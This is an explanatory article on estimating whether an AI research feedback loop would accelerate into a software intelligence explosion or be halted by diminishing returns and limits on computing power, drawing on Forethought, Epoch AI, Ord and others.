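# Estimating the probability that bottlenecks halt an AI feedback loop, and why a roughly even chance has been proposed

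## The feedback loop, and what it means for it to halt

An AI feedback loop arises when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Each improvement makes the systems better at finding the next one, so progress could keep accelerating for some time. It could also slow down, because the easiest improvements are found first and even excellent researchers may run short of computing power for experiments, or of something else that better algorithms don't supply. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, so people have started trying to estimate the probability of each outcome.

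Several analysts put the chance of sustained acceleration near 50%, but they are not all forecasting the same thing. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, give roughly even odds that progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research on its own software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a figure of 40–60% among experts for the looser claim that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress being compressed into less than one.

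### One turn of the loop

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better successor, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Much of the work since then disputes that certainty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI could automate all of AI research without setting off an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough or some other input runs short.

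Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems good enough to do all of its research. Some of the chips run copies of the AI, which read results, propose changes, write code and set up experiments, and other chips run the experiments. If the copies find a design that does the same work with half the computing power, they have doubled algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a given level of performance takes. The company builds the design into its next model, or patches it into the current one where possible. The same chips can then run about twice as many AI researchers, or fewer and more capable ones, and these start on the next improvement. This is the software feedback loop. If it sustains an acceleration of AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

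*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, uses "software" to mean essentially everything in an AI system except the hardware: the structure of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the methods for getting good data, the fine-tuning that follows the main training run, the prompts, and the "scaffolding", code around a model that lets it use tools or work through a problem in several calls. Some of these parts take much longer to change than others. Training a new leading model takes about three months by Davidson and colleagues' estimate, while a new scaffold can be ready almost at once.

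Some software improvements make AI cheaper to run, and others let it do things it could not do before. Only the first kind has an obvious unit of measurement. Forethought puts both on one scale by counting a new capability as a "doubling" of software if it raises the AI's total intellectual output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This convention is reasonable, but applying it takes a lot of judgement, since nobody has a good way to measure how much extra research a smarter model gets done.

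Automation would also bring a one-off jump in speed, which is easy to mistake for the feedback loop itself. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so once training ends the same chips can run an enormous number of copies. In 2025 Forethought put the number at probably hundreds of thousands, and expected many millions within a few years. The extra copies would speed up progress immediately. As a rough estimate, the time in which software doubles might fall from six months to one or two. The rest of the argument is about whether progress then accelerates from this new pace or slows back down.

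### The two slower loops through chips

More computing power also makes AI better, and AI can help supply it. Davidson and colleagues describe a chip technology loop, in which AI takes over the intellectual work of the semiconductor industry at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Better chips run more and better AI, which then designs better chips. In their chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate the factories and do the mining and transport the factories depend on, so the number of chips also grows.

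Both loops run more slowly than the software loop. Building a new factory takes years. Existing factories can begin printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference compared with the existing stock. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every twelve months. If the number of chips has grown at a similar rate, a new design needs about a year of production to match everything made before it.

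Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take over the three kinds of work in order of their delays, shortest first. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies own the data and workflows they would need to automate it. Chip research depends on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice inside other firms. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance.

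In another loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues regard it as self-evident that this is happening inside individual AI firms.

If the software loop halted, better chips would still make room for further software improvements. Davidson and colleagues raise their odds of acceleration to about 75% once AI also designs the chips, and to about 90% once it also makes them. The software loop gets most of the attention because it could run within months, inside one company, on chips the company already owns.

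### Returns to research

Forethought offers a toy version of the software loop. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Improvements get harder to find, so suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The doubling after that takes eighteen papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers doubles each time.

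If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, and each later doubling takes 50% more papers than the one before, ideas are still getting harder to find. But each doubling takes less time (2 months, then 1.5, then 1.125), and the infinite series would be over within eight months.

The two cases differ in whether each doubling of software takes more than twice as much work as the one before. Analysts summarize this with the returns to software research, or r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. In the slowing case r is about 0.63, and in the accelerating case it is about 1.7. 80,000 Hours frames the same test as whether doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips constant, at least doubles the quality of the algorithms.

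The general form of the argument comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Two works that apply it to AI are Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Write A for the level of software and R for the research effort going on at a given moment. Then

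dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many get twice as much done; below 1 they partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β describes how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its role plainer:

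growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Each time software doubles, the growth rate that a given research effort can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

While humans do the research, R is the number of people the companies hire. They must keep hiring to keep software growing at a steady rate. On that steady path, the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ/β, which is r. So r can be measured before the loop has closed, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that this requires only two historical growth rates.

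Now let AI supply all the research. With a fixed stock of chips c, research effort is c multiplied by efficiency, so R = c·A. Substituting gives

growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r > 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential at a constant rate.

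Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold another way, by adding up every path through which software affects its own improvement. The direct path has strength 1−β. The path through AI researchers has a strength equal to how much better software raises AI capabilities, multiplied by how much higher capabilities raise research output. The loop accelerates if the total exceeds 1. In the simple model, the second path contributes exactly λ, so the condition is again λ > β. In reality, if research were bottlenecked by something that AI could not provide, one link in the second path would weaken and reduce the whole product.

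The simple model leaves this out. It treats thinking as the only input to research, and Epoch AI cautions that if experiments matter too, and software progress does not make them much cheaper, the model overstates the case for acceleration. (A warning about notation for anyone who goes to the sources: Ord uses the letter r for the combined exponent 1+λ−β. It crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β and otherwise takes different values.)

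### A worked example

If λ = 1 and the first doubling of software takes six months, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 1.19 at r = 0.8, exactly 1 at r = 1, and about 0.89 at r = 1.2.

| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 7.1 months | 6 months | 5.3 months |
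| 5th doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| 10th doubling | 28.5 months | 6 months | 2.1 months |
| All ten together | 148 months | 60 months | 38 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. This takes a little over three years at r = 1.2 and a little over twelve at r = 0.8. For the first year or so, though, an observer would have trouble telling the two loops apart, because the second doubling takes less than two months longer at r = 0.8 and measurements of software progress are much noisier than that.

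Acceleration is also fairly gentle when r is just above the threshold. It is much faster at higher values. At r = 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, so if the first takes a month, doublings come every few days within a few months. Duplication of effort, which lowers λ, weakens the acceleration further. With r still at 1.2, lowering λ to 0.5 means each doubling takes 94% as long as the last instead of 89%. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while λ and the starting pace strongly affect how noticeable the change would be.

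### Acceleration as one stretch of an S-curve

At r = 1.2, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into about 55 months, after which software would be infinitely good. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes this. The usual view is that the equation holds for a while but fails before that point, much as exponential growth describes a population well until it fills its habitat. Such growth follows an S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The textbook equation subtracts a term that is negligible at first and dominates later, as in dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where growth stops at the ceiling K.

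In the worked example, where r = 1.2, software would have to double about 45 times before a doubling took less than a day. That is a gain of more than thirteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but Davidson and colleagues guess that software on given chips has room for about twelve. In the model, this means r cannot stay at 1.2. Forethought notes that r must fall to zero at the limit, where more research no longer helps, and the loop stops accelerating when r falls below 1.

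Acceleration can also end early. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work but not another. Suppose two necessary steps in training a model use the same amount of computing power, and AI cuts one step's use to almost zero. The two steps together now need about half as much computing power as before, and further progress on the faster step saves almost nothing. An engineer working on the model would see real, self-sustaining acceleration until the spurt ended.

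Ord adds a limit on how fast progress can go to the limits on how far it can go. The time each turn of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, probably cannot shrink to zero, because experiments and training runs take time. He shows that if the generation time has any fixed minimum, progress cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however much each turn adds. Progress can still be faster than exponential for a long while. The course he finds plausible starts with exponential growth at a human pace. Growth then speeds up as AI shortens each turn of the loop. Once the turns cannot get any shorter, growth becomes very fast but steadily exponential, and finally it levels off.

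So every version of the loop halts eventually, if "halt" means that each further gain takes longer than the last, even though progress continues. A useful forecast has to be about where on the curve this happens, because a loop that never accelerates has very different consequences from one that accelerates through three orders of magnitude, or through ten. Davidson and colleagues estimate that three orders of magnitude of effective compute (physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) was worth about one step like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A real software intelligence explosion could therefore end with AI only one such step further on. Ord's stretch of steady, fast progress is also hard to classify, because gains there come neither faster nor slower, so a forecaster needs to decide in advance how to score it.

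### Choosing the event

Before assigning a probability, a forecaster has to settle several things that published estimates settle in different ways.

One choice is whether to define the event as acceleration or as an amount of progress in a given time. A slowing loop can produce more progress in a year than an accelerating one. Suppose automation cuts the first doubling to one month and r is 0.8. The loop slows from the start, so it has halted by the definition above, yet software improves more than a hundredfold in the first year. If the first doubling instead takes six months and r is 1.2, the loop accelerates, but software improves only a little over fourfold in the first year. Society would have more trouble keeping up with the first loop, even though it counts as halted. Forethought defines its event as an amount of progress, for this or a similar reason, and its estimate depends heavily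 on the amount chosen. It gives about 60% for more than three years of progress in under a year, and about 20% for more than ten.

The measure of progress also matters, because an acceleration in algorithmic efficiency may not show up in AI's general capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and the loop needs only the narrow ones.

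Analysts hold the stock of chips fixed to isolate the software loop, but in reality companies will keep buying more. Suppose r is again 0.8, with λ = 1 and software initially doubling every six months, but the stock of chips now doubles every year, which is slower than the 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Software growth then speeds up and approaches one doubling every three months. (For r below 1, the long-run growth rate of software is r/(1−r) times that of chips, here four times.) The same value of r leads to a halt when the stock of chips is fixed, and the speed-up would end if companies stopped buying chips.

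Forethought's forecast is also conditional. It asks what would happen after AI can do all the work of AI research, not whether or when AI will get there. An unconditional forecast has to multiply by the chance of full automation by some date, which requires a definition of full automation. Cunningham and colleagues define it by ability and cost: AI can make improvements at least as good as human researchers', on its own and at no greater expense. Companies might meet that standard and still employ humans for years.

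Finally, governments or companies might slow the loop on purpose. Forethought sets this possibility aside, as do Davidson and colleagues, who add that it lowers the all-things-considered chance of acceleration. Deliberate action could also produce exponential growth at a constant rate, which the equation makes almost impossible because it requires r to be exactly 1. Forethought suggests that people might restrict progress when it feels too fast and ease the restrictions when it feels too slow, as they did with lockdowns during the COVID pandemic, and so keep growth near a constant rate.

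A hypothetical forecaster's estimates show how much these choices can change a probability estimate. She thinks there is a 70% chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2030. If it does, she gives the software loop a 50% chance of accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, and a 70% chance if the supply grows as it does now. If the loop accelerates with a fixed supply, she thinks there is a 60% chance of three years' progress within one year. If it does not accelerate, she still gives that much progress a 20% chance because of the initial jump in speed. Whatever the technical facts, she thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody deliberately stops any acceleration before it starts.

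| Event | Working | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration, given full automation, chips fixed, no deliberate slowdown | her direct estimate | 50% |
| The same, with chips growing | her direct estimate | 70% |
| Three years' progress in one, given full automation, chips fixed, no deliberate slowdown | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 40% |
| Full automation by the end of 2030, followed by acceleration, chips fixed, no deliberate slowdown | 0.7 × 0.5 | 35% |
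| The same, with deliberate slowdowns counted | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 28% |

Her views are the same in the first row and the last. Subtracting a row's number from 100% does not always give the probability of a halt. In the first row, the other 50% is the chance that the loop closes and fails to accelerate. In the last row, the remainder is 72%, but 30 points of that are the chance that AI has not yet automated the research by the end of 2030, in which case there is no closed loop to halt. Another 7 points are the chance that the loop would have accelerated but people stopped it. Only the other 35 points come from diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

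## How steeply returns to AI research diminish

Estimating r, the returns to software research, requires the growth rates of software and research effort over the same period. Nobody has measured either very well, and the estimates most relevant to AI are close enough to the threshold of 1 that measurement errors could put them on the wrong side of it.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Chess provides a worked example. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure how much stronger each new version plays. They converted the gains in strength into gains in algorithmic efficiency. For research effort, they counted the tests of proposed changes that ran each day on the project's testing platform. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23% a year, so

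r ≈ 0.55 / 0.23 ≈ 2.4

This estimate is well above 1 and probably wrong. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full growth equation to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, they got an r of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

Simple division is reliable only if effort and efficiency have both been growing exponentially for a while. If a team of constant size improves a program by 20% in a year, the division gives infinity because effort has not grown, even though the improvement came from the team's continued work. Stockfish has a milder version of this problem. In the fitted equation, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 31%, so a lot of the improvement would have come without any growth in testing. Progress was also uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions.

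For the US economy as a whole, the two methods roughly agree. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27, and the fitted value is about 0.25. But Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, from these data alone, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Accepting the 0.25 therefore requires some other reason to think that the researchers they counted were driving the growth. For chess, the data do rule out no effect, although the developers may have run more tests when improvements looked easy to find, which would bias the estimate.

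### Epoch AI's estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues did this work at Epoch AI, and they also estimated r for four other kinds of software. These include reinforcement learning, which trains AI by trial and error and was measured by how little practice the AI needs; logic solvers, which search for a way to make a complicated logical formula true; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

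| Field | Measured progress in efficiency | r by simple division | Fitted r | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 55% a year | 2.4 | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| Image recognition | doubled every 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubled every 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers | doubled every 2 years, 1997–2018 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
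| Linear programming | doubled every 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

(The ranges in the last column cover 90% of the probability.)

The last four rows rest on much less evidence than the first. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers that a bibliographic database had tagged with the topic. For image recognition, the simple division implies that the number of authors doubled about every thirteen months. One data point cannot determine an equation with several unknowns, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior (a spread of values judged plausible in advance) and narrows it using the data. Their prior for r had a median of 1 and ran from about 0.03 to 37. All four fitted values are closer to 1 than simple division would put them, probably in part because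 the prior pulled them toward its median.

The estimate of 3.5 for logic solvers is especially rough, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Its two-year doubling time combines the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

An estimate for language models would be more useful than any of these. Forethought mentions a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI that found r to be at least as high for language models as for image recognition, but the published figures come from other fields because few fields have good records of both progress and effort. Language models have a usable estimate of progress, but it is harder to decide who counts as a researcher, because in a young field the number of people working on the leading systems can grow far faster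 than the number working in the field overall. With efficiency doubling every eight months, r is 1 if the right count of researchers also doubles every eight months, and 3 if it doubles every two years.

Of the estimates in the table, Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess, where the data are best, and treats its value of 0.83 as weak evidence against an acceleration. Forethought starts from image recognition, which it considers the best evidence on AI. The chess estimate is based on hundreds of measurements, but building a chess engine is not much like training large neural networks. Image recognition is much more similar, but its estimate comes from one growth rate and a count of authors.

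### Adjusting for automated research on fixed chips

Forethought published two estimates of r in 2025, one in March by Eth and Davidson and a more detailed one in August by Davidson and Houlden. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, a value for humans improving image recognition, and make five adjustments to estimate r for AI improving itself on a fixed stock of chips.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
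| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point: image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new, larger scale of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements used up by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

Some data support the adjustment for capability. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently can train the same model at half the cost, or a more capable one at the same cost. The more capable model may be worth more than twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the improvement is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and uses 2.

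The factor of 1.45 for post-training is a judgement. Fine-tuning, scaffolding and better prompts add gains that the image-recognition data don't capture, and some of them let AI work faster. But these gains might run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

Computing power for experiments has grown along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress credited to researchers is due to the extra computing power. The estimated returns to research therefore have to be reduced, and the size of the reduction is also a judgement. Forethought reduces the estimate by only a quarter. It argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that because those runs have grown too, companies can't run more experiments of that size than before.

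More chips also let researchers look for methods that only work at larger scales, where nobody had yet found the easy ideas. Forethought estimates this effect from two studies. OpenAI found that the efficiency of image recognition at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months. Epoch AI used a different method and found a doubling time of 9 months. Forethought attributes the difference to new scales of hardware and multiplies r by 9/16. This adjustment is rough, since the studies also cover different years and could disagree for other reasons.

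The last adjustment depends almost entirely on Forethought's assumption that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limits and that r falls linearly to zero over that distance, losing 0.17 for each order of magnitude. At the recent pace, software would gain three orders of magnitude by 2030. If AI automated research after only one, r would still be about 1.5. Earlier automation therefore makes acceleration more likely, provided that AI tools have not already used up the easy improvements.

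Together, the five adjustments multiply r by about 0.86, so the large ones nearly cancel. The result is sensitive to each of them. For example, a capability factor of 1.7, as in the machine-learning experiments, gives an r of about 1.0, while a factor of 2.5 gives about 1.5. Applying the same adjustments to the chess estimate gives about 0.7. Forethought acknowledges this kind of uncertainty by using a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of its median of 1.2.

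In March, Forethought had reached a similar range with fewer steps. It put r at about 1 to 4 under current conditions, and at about 0.5 to 2 with the stock of chips fixed. The low end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the high end if methods like prompting and scaffolding can produce substantial progress.

The translation of capability into extra copies is the most speculative step, so Forethought also estimates r without it, counting only gains in how efficiently models run. Making training four times as efficient makes running a model two to four times as efficient, which lowers the starting estimate of r from 1.4 to about 1. Other ways to reduce the compute needed to run models, such as storing their numbers less precisely or training a small model to imitate a large one, might raise it to somewhere between 1 and 2. Forethought concludes that r is still fairly likely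 to exceed 1. But this version omits the three downward adjustments in the table, which would reduce the estimate to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration on fixed chips therefore seems hard to make without gains in capability.

### The case that returns are far too low

The futurist Ramez Naam, usually an optimist about technology, calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself, let alone run away. If strength here is proportional to r, this would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, below the bottom of Forethought's range.

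When Naam wrote in September 2026, AI was already helping to improve AI, but he saw no runaway acceleration. He argues that AI companies have kept up their pace only by using exponentially more resources, and that they may now also need better AI just to maintain it. On this view, AI could do a large and growing share of the research without speeding up progress, because the problems would be getting harder at the same rate.

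This explains well how a loop could exist and have little effect. But the growth in resources does not settle the question, because in the standard model steady progress requires exponentially growing effort at any finite value of r. The answer depends on how fast effort grows compared with results, and sceptics can draw on several kinds of evidence about this besides Naam's.

Forethought accepts that returns to research diminish more steeply in most fields than they have in software. In the whole US economy, r is about 0.25 to 0.32. If software becomes more like the average field as it matures, its r could fall below 1 well before anyone automates the research. Computer hardware is an exception. Forethought cites Davidson's estimates of about 7 for hardware generally and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though both may be somewhat too high. These estimates suggest that r varies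 widely between fields and can stay high for several decades.

The choice of fields may also make software look better than it is. People study the fields where progress was impressive. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds that Forethought cites, close to half of the families had seen essentially no gain in efficiency over several decades, at least on large problems. About a quarter had doubled every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled in less than a year on average. (Forethought nonetheless gets an r of about 4 from the same survey, by dividing the median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programmers and computer science graduates. It warns that the assumptions behind this are questionable.)

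Sceptics can also argue that these estimates credit researchers with progress that came from computing power. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates, based on AI labs, of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for researchers and 1.3 for computing power. Dividing the software rate by the researcher rate gives an r of about 1.3. But if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output, the returns to researchers' work alone fall about threefold, to well below 1. Forethought's adjustment for the same problem reduces the estimate by only a quarter, so much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about the size of this correction.

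How steeply returns seem to diminish depends on how progress is measured. In data on the chess program Stockfish, efficiency grew 55% a year, and dividing that by the 23% growth in testing gives an r of 2.4. The same progress can be measured in Elo, the rating system for chess players. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 99 Elo points, so the program gained about 63 points a year, which is only 2% for a program rated 3,000. Dividing that by the same growth in testing gives an r of about 0.1.

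Erdil and colleagues recommend choosing a measure on which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponentially growing results. For chess, this favours efficiency over Elo. For the feedback loop, the measure should reflect how much research the improved AI can do. Suppose an AI capabilities index rises by the same number of points each year while spending doubles. This looks like sharply diminishing returns if each point adds a fixed amount of research, but like steady exponential progress if each point multiplies the AI's research output by the same factor.

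Any estimate of the loop's strength, including Naam's and Forethought's, needs a conversion of this kind. Forethought's factor of 2 for capability is also a choice of axis, and it favours acceleration. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the question needs better data. A shortfall of five to ten times is larger than any single adjustment in Forethought's list, but the choice between Elo and efficiency changed the chess estimate by a factor of more than twenty.

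### Why measures of efficiency growth disagree

Even people who agree to measure efficiency get very different growth rates. Forethought collected these:

| Measure | Period | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training image recognition, by OpenAI | 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Running image recognition, by OpenAI | 2012–2017 | 15 months |
| Training image recognition, by Epoch AI | 2012–2022 | 9 months |
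| Training language models, by Epoch AI | 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% range 5 to 14) |
| Training translation systems, by OpenAI | shorter | 4 to 6 months |
| Training AI to play Go, by OpenAI | shorter | 4 months |
| Training AI to play the video game Dota, by OpenAI | shorter | 25 days |
| Price of running language models | from November 2021 | 3.6 months |

For a given number of researchers, r is inversely proportional to the doubling time. Replacing Epoch AI's doubling time of 9 months for image recognition with OpenAI's 16 months would reduce r from 1.4 to about 0.8, which is also the estimate for chess.

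Some of the disagreement comes from method. Researchers can't observe efficiency directly, so they infer it. Some pick a benchmark and a passing score, then track how much computing power a system needs to reach it. Others build a statistical model of performance across many systems to estimate an average rate of improvement. Erdil and colleagues consider neither method completely satisfactory, because a single number can't fully describe efficiency. An innovation can save much more computing power in a large training run than in a small one, and a narrow benchmark can come to need less computing power to pass while a broader one hardly changes. The Dota figure comes from a short period on a single game, so presumably nobody would extrapolate its 25-day doubling time over a decade.

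The measures also refer to different kinds of progress. AI systems can become more efficient to train, become more efficient to run, or learn from fewer examples. The simplest version of the feedback loop depends on running efficiency, since that determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. Epoch AI points out that its image-recognition data concern training efficiency and its reinforcement-learning data concern the number of examples needed, so an r of 1 is not exactly the right threshold for either.

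Most of the figures also leave out post-training. Forethought cites an analysis in which individual post-training techniques often improved performance in a particular domain as much as multiplying training compute by five, and occasionally by about a hundred. For language models, it settles on a doubling time of about six months, between the 8 months for training, which it thinks is too slow, and the 3.6 months for prices, which it thinks is too fast. The August paper's figure is three months, because Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software to account for the gain in capability.

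Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. Prices are public, but they are an imperfect measure of software progress because they also depend on what the chips cost and how much profit the seller takes. Forethought thinks software probably accounts for most, but not all, of the fall in the older price series.

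Suppose, for example, that the chips deliver 40% more computing power per dollar each year, and competition among sellers halves the price of a given amount of computing. Together these would account for a 2.8-fold fall in price, leaving 4.6-fold for software. The doubling time would then be about 5.4 months instead of 3.2, and an r of 2 calculated from prices would be corrected to about 1.2.

Companies can also shift costs from running a model to training it. If a company trains a small model for longer than usual, or trains it to imitate a larger one, the small model can match an older system at a much lower price per answer. That price does not reflect the extra computing power used in training, which during a software explosion would have to come from the same fixed stock of chips. Prices can also understate progress, because they measure how cheaply AI can do what it could already do,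 not the value of a model that can do something new.

### How far software can improve

If r is above 1 today, how long it stays there depends on how much software can improve on the same chips. The effective limits on that improvement are the least certain input to the calculation. Forethought estimates them in two stages, using human learning as a reference point.

Forethought assumes that the first AI able to do all of AI research takes 10²⁸ arithmetic operations to train, and that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. If the AI is about as good as a human expert, human learning is four orders of magnitude more efficient. Both numbers are very uncertain, so Forethought widens its estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

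The second stage asks how much better than the brain a learning system could be. The answer is a list of possible gains, most of them guesses:

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Enough data for a system of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
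| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
| Better basic learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

Multiplied together, these gains come to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the first stage brings the total to between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the total is equivalent to 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate.

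Some of the individual items are easy to believe. A human expert in machine learning has spent only a small part of their life studying it, and neurons can only adjust their connections using local signals, a limit computers don't have. It is much less clear that the gains multiply, or that AI could find them without more chips. The total is also far larger than the largest measured gain Forethought found, which was two orders of magnitude in three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

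If r starts at 1.2 and falls in a straight line, as Forethought assumes, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the distance to the limits. That is one order of magnitude if the limits are 6 orders of magnitude away, 1.8 if they are 11 away, and 2.7 if they are 16 away. On the median estimates, then, the loop accelerates for less than two orders of magnitude and then slows down, although software keeps improving for a long time. If r starts at 2.4 and the limits are 11 away, acceleration lasts for more than six. Within these ranges, the starting value matters more than the distance.

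The straight line is a guess. Forethought says that returns could start to diminish much more steeply while software is still far from its limits, perhaps because the remaining improvements require enormous experiments, or could stay near their current level until software is within an order of magnitude of those limits.

The largest item in the table, the brain's shortage of data, is based on the Chinchilla scaling law, an empirical rule for dividing computing power between a language model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Under this rule, a model should be trained on about 20 words or word fragments for each of its adjustable parameters. If each of the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections counts as a parameter, and a person takes in one piece of data per second for 30 years, the brain gets about two million times less data than it should under the rule. Forethought reports a calculation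 that a smaller system with more data could then match the brain using 4.5 orders of magnitude less computing power.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The rule describes artificial networks trained on text, and nobody has shown that it holds for brains. Counting one piece of data per second is also fairly arbitrary, because the eyes alone take in far more. Forethought concedes that the best balance for a brain could be completely different, but still thinks a human lifetime is probably too short to make full use of one.

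The doubt also affects r, because the last of Forethought's five adjustments assumes that ten orders of magnitude remain. If discarding the Chinchilla argument reduced that number to seven, r would lose 0.24 per order of magnitude instead of 0.17, and by 2030 it would be just under 1 instead of 1.2.

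## Whether a fixed supply of computing power caps progress

AI research is experimental. Researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works, and that takes chips. Good planning lets them learn more from the same chips, but only up to a point. Beyond that, adding researchers only makes the wait for chips longer.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the limit on computing power as the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. Each new idea takes more experiments to find than the last. Once a company is running as many useful experiments a month as its chips allow, progress therefore has to slow down, rather than hold at a very fast pace as an optimist might expect.

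Some models of the feedback loop leave out the limit on computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only AI replacing human thinking. It lists experimental compute (computing power used to test research ideas) as a possible bottleneck for later work to examine.

### The production function and its cap

Economists have a standard formula for an output that needs two inputs, the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

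Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and Y is the pace of software progress before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find. All three equal 1 today. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour at the starting point, and Forethought assumes equal weights, α = 0.5.

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. Economists more often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. At σ = 1, where ρ = 0, each doubling of labour raises the pace by the same percentage forever (about 41% with equal weights). If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. The labour term then disappears from the formula and leaves

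maximum Y = α^(1/ρ) · K = 2^(−1/ρ) when α = 0.5 and K = 1

No number of AI researchers can push the pace above this cap, however clever they are.

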